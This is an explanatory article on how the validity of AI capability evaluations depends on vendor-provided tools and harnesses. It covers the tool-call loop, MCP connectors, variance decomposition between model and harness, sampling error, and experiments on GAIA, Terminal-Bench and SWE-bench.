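# Validity of capability evaluations that use vendor-provided tool integrations

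## How a language model is tested with tools

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. In the simplest kind, evaluators give written questions to a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and count the correct answers. A model alone can only produce text, so evaluators also give it tools for searching the web, opening pages, running code and reading files when they want to test whether it can research a topic, analyse a data file or repair a program. These tools often come from the vendor, the company that develops the model and sells access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both sell their models with a web search tool that runs on the company's own servers.

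A score from such a test depends on the model, the vendor's search product, the software that connects the two, and sometimes on whether the answers were available on the web. Validity concerns what conclusions the score supports about the model or any of the other parts.

### The tool-call loop

A language model uses a tool by writing a request that another program carries out. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, manages its context and determines when to stop. An agent is a model and a harness working together through repeated tool calls.

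Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of the company's developer documentation, describes the loop for its Claude models. With a grader at the end, a test goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes. The code behind the tool stays hidden from the model.
2. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, such as a search query.
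3. A program runs the call. Depending on the tool, this happens on the evaluator's machine or on the vendor's servers.
4. The result goes into the context, the text that the model receives at its next step, together with everything that came before.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until the model outputs an answer without a tool call, or until the run hits a limit.
6. A grader compares the answer with a reference answer.

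*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how much work the harness does. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, but the model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. Past a threshold, Codex therefore compacts the conversation, replacing the full history with a shorter list of items. One of those items is encrypted, so an evaluator who later reads the transcript (the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results) cannot see all the information the model had. The start of the prompt is also partly hidden, because OpenAI's server writes the system message and sets the order of the opening items.

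*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six functions: what the model observes, what stays in its context, how the loop runs, which actions the model can take, what the system stores between steps, and how it checks results and enforces rules. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

### Where the tools run

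An evaluator can test a language model with built-in tools, which the vendor supplies with the model, or with shared tools, which the evaluator gives in the same form to every model in the test.

When an evaluator enables Anthropic's web search, page fetching or code execution, Anthropic's servers run every call. One request can trigger several searches before the evaluator's program receives a response, which lists the calls and their results. The server limits how many rounds of calls it runs per request. If it reaches the limit, it returns a response marked as paused, and the evaluator's program must send the conversation back for the work to continue.

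Anthropic's tools for shell commands, text editing, memory, and control of a computer or browser are also built-in, but the company publishes only the format of the calls, and the evaluator's own program executes them. Anthropic recommends these formats over home-made equivalents. It has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them and reports that Claude calls such tools more reliably and recovers from errors better, though it gives no figure for the advantage. If the advantage is real, giving every model the same home-made shell does not make a test fully neutral, because the models will not have had equal practice with that tool.

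OpenAI offers web search, search over files the developer has uploaded, and a shell that runs either in a container on OpenAI's side or on the developer's machine. A code interpreter also runs on OpenAI's servers, according to Symfony's *OpenAI Server Tools*, a guide for web developers. "File access" can therefore mean a command that reads the evaluator's disk, or a search over copies the evaluator has sent to the vendor.

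| Built-in tool | Vendor | Who executes the call |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Anthropic, OpenAI | Vendor |
| Page fetching | Anthropic | Vendor |
| Code execution | Anthropic, OpenAI | Vendor |
| Search over uploaded files | OpenAI | Vendor |
| Shell commands | Anthropic | Evaluator |
| Shell commands | OpenAI | Vendor or evaluator |
| Text editing, memory, computer and browser control | Anthropic | Evaluator |

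Tools also change while their names stay the same. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists three available versions of the web search tool, each with a date in its identifier. The February 2026 version added a step in which the model writes code to filter the results before they enter its context. Two evaluators who both report "Claude with web search" may therefore have tested different versions of the tool. Tool availability also depends on the platform through which customers use Claude. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes page fetching as unavailable through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

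### Connectors and complete vendor agents

Many tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and services. It first shipped in November 2024, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026), and the current version dates from July 28, 2026. Anthropic counts more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

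A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools, and the host is the AI application that uses them. The host gets a list of tools from each server and shows the model the combined list. When the model outputs a tool call, the host sends it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. The server may run on the user's computer, for example to read local files, or on another company's machines. Under the protocol's design principles, a server receives only the context it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host.

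A connector links an MCP server to a user's account. Anthropic uses the word for an MCP server that someone has added to a Claude account. OpenAI maintains its own connectors for services such as Google Workspace and Dropbox, according to documentation from LangChain, which makes agent software.

With MCP, evaluators can build shared tools with less work, because they can write one server and attach it to several vendors' agents. However, each host may present that server's tools to the model differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first loads only the names of MCP tools and fetches a tool's full description when the model is about to use it. Another host could load all the descriptions at the start.

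Claude Code and Codex are complete agents that combine the vendor's model, harness and tools in one product. Anthropic writes, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can read the files in the folder where the user starts it and run any command that the user could run. It also adds its own messages to the conversation, such as a note that a file has changed on disk. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a package that lets evaluators run the same agent loop inside their own software.

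Codex gives its model a single list of tools: a local shell and a planning tool from Codex itself, web search from OpenAI's servers, and tools from any MCP servers the user has added. Bolin explains that Codex also has separate base instructions for particular models. An evaluator who switches from one OpenAI model to another in Codex may therefore change the instructions too, and would then be comparing models and instructions together.

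Personal settings can also make results differ. When someone signs in to Claude Code, it adds the connectors from their account and loads saved notes and instruction files from earlier work. Anthropic offers a "bare mode" that skips nearly all of this and recommends it for scripted runs that need the same result on every machine. An evaluator who doesn't use bare mode or something similar is testing the model together with their own connectors, notes and instruction files.

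### One question, followed through the loop

In an invented example, an evaluator gives an agent a spreadsheet of one commuter's bus journeys in March and asks on how many days a day pass would have cost less than the single fares. The first sheet lists each journey and its fare, and the second gives the address of the bus company's price page. The pass costs $7, and the correct answer is 6. Questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, have a similar structure. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page on GAIA describes a middle level of difficulty that combines several tools over several steps, and a grader that accepts only an exact match.

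Before the model produces any output, the evaluator decides which tools to offer it and whether to instruct it to answer with only a number.

Next the agent has to open the spreadsheet. A local shell can read it from the evaluator's disk, whereas Anthropic's hosted code tool needs a copy on Anthropic's servers. The choice of tool can also affect later steps. As a security measure, Anthropic's page-fetching tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, and Anthropic counts addresses from tools on the evaluator's side but not from its own containers. The agent can therefore open the price page immediately if a local shell prints its address, but if the hosted code tool prints it, the fetch fails and the agent has to find the page through a search. The agent can't download the page from inside the container either, because the container has no internet access, according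 to *Tool Use Concepts*, a guide to Claude's tools.

When a model searches the web, the results it sees depend on how the search engine the vendor uses ranks pages and on how the harness then processes the results. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) found that in October 2025 Claude Code kept only the title and address of each result and discarded the page's date and an encrypted copy of its content.

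An agent can reach the right page and still not get its content. Anthropic's web fetch tool does not support pages built with JavaScript in the browser, so a price table built that way would be missing. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a set of notes by one tester, describes a long tutorial that came back as a title, a notice and an empty menu. In another trial, a limit of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) cut the text off in the navigation links, before the tutorial began. One person's trials can't show how often these failures happen, but both follow from how the tool works.

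The tool may also return a stored copy of the page. If that copy dates from when the pass cost $6, the agent may well count too many days and be marked wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. An agent that reads the live page can also be marked wrong if the bus company raises its price after the evaluator has written the reference answer. A failed fetch is easy to overlook because Anthropic's system reports the error inside a response with a success code.

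The agent then totals the fares by day. It can do this exactly with a code tool, but without one the model has to do the sums in text. If the vendor's hidden loop pauses at its limit and the evaluator's program treats the paused response as final, the grader receives unfinished work. If the conversation has grown long, Claude Code summarises it, and Anthropic warns that the summary may drop detailed instructions from early on, which could include the request for a bare number.

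If the correct answer is "6", exact matching marks "about 6 days" wrong. *What is GAIA?*, a set of notes on building an agent for that benchmark, describes using a second, cheaper model to shorten long answers. That model occasionally altered correct answers, so it was replaced with fixed text rules. The last two fixes, a more reliable search engine and working access to the test's files, did not change the agent's main model.

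Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness controls how the context is built, how tools are run, how their output is interpreted, and when to retry, summarise or stop, yet results are published under the model's name alone.

### Three readings of one score

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same score can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Suppose an agent using its vendor's own tools correctly answers 70 of 100 questions like the one about bus fares.

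Someone may take a score of 70 as a property of the model, meaning that it would do research and calculation at about this level with a different harness and other tools. On this reading, a missing price table or an unusually good search engine interferes with the measurement. The claim needs evidence from beyond the single run, such as a comparison of models in one specified harness, or tests of several models in several harnesses, from which a variance formula can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. It also depends on elicitation, the effort the evaluator put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do.

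The 70 may instead describe the whole system, meaning this model in this harness, with these versions of the tools, in this week. The missing price table then counts as part of the result, because a customer using the same product would have encountered it too. This reading requires the least inference, but it does require a full record of the configuration, because otherwise nobody can tell which system the number describes.

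The score of 70 may also be read as a prediction of performance in use, meaning that an accountant who gives this agent a pile of spreadsheets can expect roughly seven usable answers in ten. This reading requires everything the system reading does, plus evidence that the accountant's files, websites and permissions resemble those in the test. An office that blocks web access for fear of prompt injection (text on a page that an agent obeys as an instruction) will be using a different system from the one tested.

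Zhang and colleagues sort the readings somewhat differently. They say that papers comparing models treat a score as a property of the model, observers of the field's progress treat it as a property of the benchmark, and people deciding on deployment treat it as a property of the agent. They hold that only the agent reading is well-defined. Their wider thesis is that the harness often matters as much as the model, but they limit it to long tasks and models of similar strength. Within those limits the argument is persuasive, but a well-defined score can still be a poor predictor. For example, an agent's GAIA score does not establish how well it will do on an employer's own files.

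Which reading matters depends on who is asking. Researchers tracking progress in models need the first reading, as do developers who plan to buy access to a model and build a harness for it. A customer choosing between Claude Code and Codex as sold needs the system reading, and would learn little from a test that ran both models in a third harness. Before relying on the winner for daily work, the customer also needs the prediction, which probably requires a trial on their own tasks.

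Safety evaluators are in a harder position. If they want to know whether a product on sale can help someone do harm, the system reading is enough. If they want to know what the model could do once somebody builds better tools for it, they need the model reading, and a low score caused by a broken page fetcher would lead them to underestimate the danger.

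## Separating the model's share of a score from the harness's share

Before treating a score as a property of the model, an evaluator needs to know how much of it came from the harness.

Zhang and colleagues predict that on long tasks, which take many steps of tool use, error recovery and context management, changing the harness will often move the score more than switching between models of similar strength. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They argue that because the harness controls the context and the retries, it determines whether the model finds out about a failed command and can try again. A stronger model will cause fewer errors, but they hold that it won't improve the response to the errors that do occur. This claim seems too strong, because the model still has to work out what an error message means and what to try next. Only measurement can settle whether the harness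 affects the score more than the model does, and Zhang and colleagues give a formula for measuring this.

### The variance formula

B(M, H) stands for the benchmark score of model M in harness H. With several models and several harnesses, the scores fill a grid with one row per model and one column per harness. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the scores in the grid differ. It splits exactly into three parts:

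variance of B(M, H) = model component + harness component + interaction

- The model component is the variance of the row averages.
- The harness component is the variance of the column averages.
- The interaction is the variance that remains. It comes from pairings that score higher or lower than the model's average and the harness's average would together predict.

Suppose two models get these scores in two harnesses:

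| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Model B | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| Average | 62 | 69 | 65.5 |

Each model's average is 0.5 points from the overall mean, so the model component is 0.5² = 0.25. Each harness's average is 3.5 points from the mean, so the harness component is 3.5² = 12.25. If the two effects added up, model A in harness 1 would score 65.5 + 0.5 − 3.5 = 62.5. It scores 60, 2.5 points less, and the other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 2.5 points, so the interaction component is 2.5² = 6.25. The three components total 18.75, of which the harness accounts for 65%, the interaction for 33% and the model for 1%.

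The two models perform differently in each harness, but the model component is tiny because the gaps nearly cancel in the averages. Model B leads by 4 points in harness 1, and model A leads by 6 points in harness 2. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports a similar reversal in real tests, where Claude beat GPT on a set of command-line tasks in the OpenHands harness but lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points.

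Zhang and colleagues also compare two simpler quantities. Harness variance is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, which is 36 for model A and 1 for model B, or 18.5 on average. Model variance is the variance across models within one harness, here 4 and 9, or 6.5 on average. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that both averages include the interaction between model and harness. The 18.5 is 12.25 from the harness alone plus 6.25 from the interaction, and the 6.5 is 0.25 from the model alone plus the same 6.25. An evaluator who reports only that harness variance is 2.8 times model variance therefore leaves out that a third of the total variance comes from particular model-harness pairings.

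### Locked-harness and factorial comparisons

A locked-harness comparison runs every model in the same specified harness, which fills one column of the grid. It ranks the models fairly in that harness but can't show whether the ranking would hold in another. With the scores above, an evaluator would recommend model B after locking harness 1 but model A after locking harness 2. Every standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others, so Zhang and colleagues accept locked comparisons only when the evaluator discloses the harness.

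A factorial comparison runs every model in every harness, with the same tasks, limits and grading throughout. Even the smallest version, with two models and two harnesses, separates the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction, and shows which rankings reverse. The number of runs grows quickly as models and harnesses are added. Wang and colleagues tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, which took 8,025 attempts. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. Comparing complete harnesses doesn't show which part of a harness made the difference, so they also built a separate harness in which they could switch off context management, planning or direct access to tools one at a time.

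Zhang and colleagues ran a grid of their own, with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each score is the average of two runs:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal harness did not retry after tool failures or compress the context. The improved harness did both, and the full harness added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. Average harness variance was 7.8 times average model variance. The three components are 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the harness and 1.81 for the interaction.

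These results fit the thesis, but the choice of models and harnesses favoured it. Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which tends to make the model component small. They also designed the minimal harness to be a weak baseline, which makes the harness component large. Without that harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3.

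### Built-in tools and uncrossed designs

A design is crossed when each model runs in several harnesses and each harness runs several models. Public leaderboards often are not crossed, because each team submits whatever combination it has built. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each task's difficulty together. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one harness. Across all runs, the harness seemed to account for 38% of the variance in ability. When Bulut kept only the runs in which models and harnesses overlapped, the harness's share fell to 14%. That estimate is imprecise because only 35 runs remained, and its plausible range is 2% to 39%.

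Built-in tools also mix the model's share of a score with the harness's. If each vendor's search tool works only with that vendor's models, a model's score with search combines the effects of the model, the tool and their pairing, and all three differ between vendors. More tasks or repeated runs would make the scores more precise but wouldn't separate these effects.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of specialist knowledge, tested five models first without tools and then with their own vendors' web search. Search raised their scores by 1.50 to 5.17 points. A model that gained more may be better at searching, but it may also have had a better search engine or have known less to begin with.

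A third condition, in which every model uses the same search tool, recovers part of the missing information. Here are some made-up scores:

| | No tool | Shared search tool | Vendor's own search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 55 | 63 |
| Model B | 44 | 57 | 58 |

An evaluator can learn four things from these scores:

- Without tools, model B leads by 4 points.
- With the same search tool, model B still leads, by 2 points.
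- The shared tool adds 15 points for model A and 13 for model B, so both models can make use of search results.
- Replacing the shared tool with the vendor's own adds 8 points for model A and 1 for model B.

Model A leads model B by 5 points when each uses its vendor's built-in tools but trails by 2 points with the shared tool, so the change of tools shifts the gap by 7 points in model A's favor. The cause of this shift is unknown. Vendor A may have the better search engine, or it may have trained model A extensively on its own tool, as Anthropic does with Claude. The shared tool may also suit model A badly. Running model B with vendor A's search would be the direct test, but this is impossible as long as vendor A offers its search only with its own models.

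*BlindToChange* (2026) runs models both in their vendors' own harnesses with built-in search and in a shared harness with one search tool from the company Exa. The shared harness keeps differences between the vendors' search products from being mistaken for differences between models. A single model can score about the same with both kinds of search. In *ShoppingComp* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.8 with built-in Google search and 15.2 with a tool based on SerpApi, a service that sells access to search-engine results. Each score was plus or minus more than 2 points. The two tools may have returned many of the same pages, so this result is weak evidence about search products that rank pages differently.

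### Evidence for and against the thesis

*How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, supports Zhang and colleagues. It applies a simple statistical method to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, to estimate how much of the variation in agents' scores comes from their models and how much from their harnesses. Choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model. Some harnesses also worked better with some models than with others.

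Bulut studied the same benchmark and got a very different answer. In 143 runs, the model accounted for 88% of the variance in ability, the harness for 8% (with a range of 4% to 14%) and the pairing of the two for 4%. The estimate is also more reliable, because models and harnesses overlapped much more than on SWE-bench Verified.

The two results may be compatible because they measure different things. The gain from picking the best harness depends on the highest scores, while a share of variance depends on every model and harness in the sample. Bulut's sample had 55 models, and including weak models increases the model's share of the variance. Someone choosing between two leading models could still gain as much from a better harness as from the better model.

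Other studies find that the model matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated average effects across several benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, attributed 41.4% of the explained variance to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the harness. However, they compared only two simple harnesses, and their three models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

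Zhang and colleagues say that a factorial experiment on long tasks would prove them wrong if it used comparable models and found that average model variance exceeded average harness variance. Studies with very unequal models do not meet that condition. The condition is hard to apply because evaluators usually judge whether models are comparable by their benchmark scores, which already depend on harnesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it as an open question.

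### How the choice of models and harnesses changes the result

*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models, but 39.2 points for the other, a Qwen model. Because variance grows with the square of the gap, the Qwen model contributes more to average harness variance than the other nine combined.

Even without the Qwen model, the result depends on a single row or column. For the remaining scores, the variance formula gives these components:

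| Scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight strongest models, seven harnesses | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| The same, plus Gemma-4-31B | 12.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Eight strongest models, without the harness Nanobot | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Among the eight strongest models, the model and harness components are about the same size. Adding Gemma-4-31B, which has the lowest average of the nine, makes the model component six times as large as the harness component. Removing Nanobot, the harness with the lowest average, nearly eliminates the harness component. The interaction between model and harness hardly changes, which suggests that the fit between the two is a more robust finding here than the average quality of either.

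*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in data from several leaderboards. When it removed one combination of benchmark and harness at a time, the estimated harness effect was among those that changed most, while the model's share was more stable.

A harness can also do badly for reasons that have little to do with its design. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an earlier comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The first figure mostly reflects the quality of the connection. Time limits can have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving OpenAI models from Codex to a harness called Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but the gap closed when each task got a larger budget. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and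 found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose when the test environment had more computing resources to spare.

### Sampling error

Small differences may also be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of similar tasks. If an agent passes a proportion *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is:

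standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

This formula fits claims about similar tasks in general. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes such claims from claims about the benchmark's own questions. If an evaluator only wants to know how well an agent does on those exact 100 tasks, the uncertainty comes only from variation between runs, not from the choice of tasks, so the interval above is too wide.

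Comparisons of two harnesses usually use the same tasks, and Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each task. Suppose 9 of the 100 tasks pass only in harness 1 and 4 pass only in harness 2, so harness 1 leads by 5 points. The standard error is √(13 − 5²/100) / 100, or 3.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +12 and includes zero. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of about 6.5 points for scores near 70%.

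Repeated attempts at a task reduce the error less than the same number of attempts at different tasks would, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks and a pass rate of 60%, the formula gives an error of 2.3 points if *n* is the 445 attempts and 5.2 points if *n* is the 89 tasks. The correct figure lies in between. Miller solves this by averaging the attempts at each task before calculating the error across tasks.

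Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed to measure the variation between runs. On 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, and changing the harness also changed 13%. Changing the model changed 26%. They calculate that a test with so few tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses on 50 tasks, which chance could produce.

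A larger test can mislead too. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In a second run, one harness trailed another by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. No difference was significant across the two runs combined. An evaluator who did only the second run would have reported a harness effect.

In a grid with one run per pairing, variation between runs is counted as part of the interaction, where it looks like a good or bad fit between model and harness. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating every pairing and estimating the variation between runs as a separate component. Errors in the data can distort the estimates more than this variation does. Bulut found two runs whose task results contradicted their reported scores, and including them would have made the interaction component more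 than five times as large.

In Zhang and colleagues' grid, all three models scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. These gains appeared in both runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps between models are much less certain, because they are at most 5 points on 100 tasks within any one harness. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals among nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

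## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Experiments that keep the model and change the harness have found gaps in success rate ranging from under 1 point to 28 points. The 28-point gap comes from a web research test in which the harnesses also had different tools. The smallest gaps come from coding tests without internet access.

### Three harnesses on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Each pairing of model and harness had three attempts at every question, for a planned total of 6,255 attempts. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

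The harnesses organise the model's work differently:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls in a single loop. This is the default GAIA agent in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner writes a short plan, an actor carries it out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work. The model plays all three roles.
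- In Planner-then-Executor, the model writes a plan without any tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

These are the Level 2 scores, in percent, excluding attempts that ended early because of a fault in one of Anthropic's tools (discussed below).

| | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 |
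| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 |

Starace predicted that Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 would show smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku, because a stronger model should need less help from its harness. At Level 1, Anthropic's models fit this prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of the five models, and Starace rejected the prediction. Gemini and GPT-5.5 did have smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku, so the rejection depends on Opus's result.

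The Opus result has a serious confound. Starace left Inspect's ReAct agent unmodified, and it came with a web browser that the model operates step by step. The other two harnesses had a text editor and a web search tool instead of the browser. Inspect's search tool uses the vendor's own search where one exists, so Claude used Anthropic's and Gemini used Google's. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools.

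Planner-Actor-Rater and Planner-then-Executor had identical tools, and Starace calls the contrast between them the clean one. This table shows how many points higher each model scored in Planner-Actor-Rater:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.9 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +25.0 | +26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.3 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 | −4.3 |

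With the tools held constant, the difference for Opus almost disappears. Haiku, the weakest model, is by far the most sensitive to the harness. This is close to what Starace originally predicted, so the evidence against that prediction is weak. The tools could account for most of the large Opus gap, but their share is unknown because Starace did not run ReAct with the search tool.

Starace also found that Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 for all three Anthropic models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5, and concluded that the benefit depends on the model family. Here too, each family used a different vendor's search tool, so the benefit may also depend on the tool.

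Starace also expected Planner-then-Executor to do best on questions with attached documents, where planning a sequence of file operations should help. The results did not support this, but only 16 questions had them. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered every Level 2 document question correctly in ReAct, so planning could not have improved their scores on those questions.

### How a fault in web_fetch hid part of the gap

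The rule that Anthropic's `web_fetch` tool opens only addresses already in the conversation interacted badly with Inspect's handling of long conversations:

1. Inspect shortened the conversation and removed earlier tool calls that contained web addresses.
2. Claude tried to fetch a page at one of those addresses.
3. Anthropic's server refused and returned the error code `url_not_in_prior_context`.
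4. Anthropic's own Python library did not recognise the code and raised an error.
5. Inspect sent the malformed result back with its next request. The server rejected the request, and the attempt ended.

Before the third round of attempts, Starace changed the library to accept the code. This stopped the library's error, but attempts still ended after the failed fetch. The fault ended 314 attempts, 242 of them in the third round. All 314 were by Anthropic's models in the two harnesses that used vendor web tools. ReAct had no such failures because it used Inspect's browser.

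For Opus at Level 2, the treatment of these attempts doubles the gap:

| | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned attempts | 258 | 258 | |
| Correct answers | 144 | 180 | |
| Attempts ended by the fault | 0 | 43 | |
| Score if those attempts count as failures | 55.8% | 69.8% | 14 points |
| Score without those attempts | 55.8% | 83.7% | 28 points |

Starace treats the second calculation as the corrected one. That calculation is right if the 43 attempts would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. But these attempts involved fetching pages, so their questions may have been harder than average. In that case, the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

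At Level 1 the fault had the opposite effect. ReAct was already Opus's best harness when failures counted, and the fault lowered the other two scores further. The gap is 13 points if the affected attempts count as failures and 3 points if they are left out.

The fault also changes which model looks better. In Planner-Actor-Rater at Level 2, Opus trails Gemini by 5 points if the affected attempts count as failures and leads by 8 or 9 points if they don't. The second result is a better measure of what Claude can do, but the first better describes the system for a customer using this combination of model, library and harness, because the failures were real.

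Starace also had to change Inspect before Gemini could run in these harnesses, because Inspect still blocked combining Google's built-in search with other tools after Google had lifted that restriction.

### Gaps on leaderboards

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared agents on a much wider range of tasks, testing nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. Their software runs agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, logs every model call and calculates costs the same way for every vendor. Before this project, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

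Kapoor and colleagues write that harnesses "dramatically impact both accuracy and cost". Their leaderboard often compares a specialised harness with a general one. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in research papers, it compares an agent designed for code repositories to a general-purpose agent. A gap between their results shows that the specialised design matters, but doesn't show which part of it makes the difference. The project also prioritised informative combinations over running every model in every harness, so some combinations have no results.

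While building the leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found several ways a false harness effect can arise. A harness can fail silently, which makes the model look weaker. They had to modify some harnesses to prevent this, and a change to OpenAI's interface broke several others. They discarded one harness's results because its built-in examples for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained leaked test data, which could have made the harness look better designed than it was.

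Keeping the model constant can be difficult. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, could send requests for the same model name to versions compressed in different ways. An evaluator who runs two harnesses through such a service may be comparing slightly different models as well as different harnesses.

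Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on a public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in a harness called Meta-Harness. This gap is well beyond the usual sampling error for these entries. They link such gaps to differences in how harnesses run commands, package context, recover from errors and decide when to stop. They also argue that the harness alone doesn't explain the scores, since the model still has to plan, write code and debug.

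### Smaller gaps in coding tests

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on 642 programming tasks from real code repositories. Before the test, the researchers checked the benchmark's original 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them. During each attempt, the agent's only network access was to the model, so differences between web tools could not affect the result.

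They used three harnesses. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and they have no such time limit. Three models with publicly available weights solved these percentages of the tasks:

| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap, from unrounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
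| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

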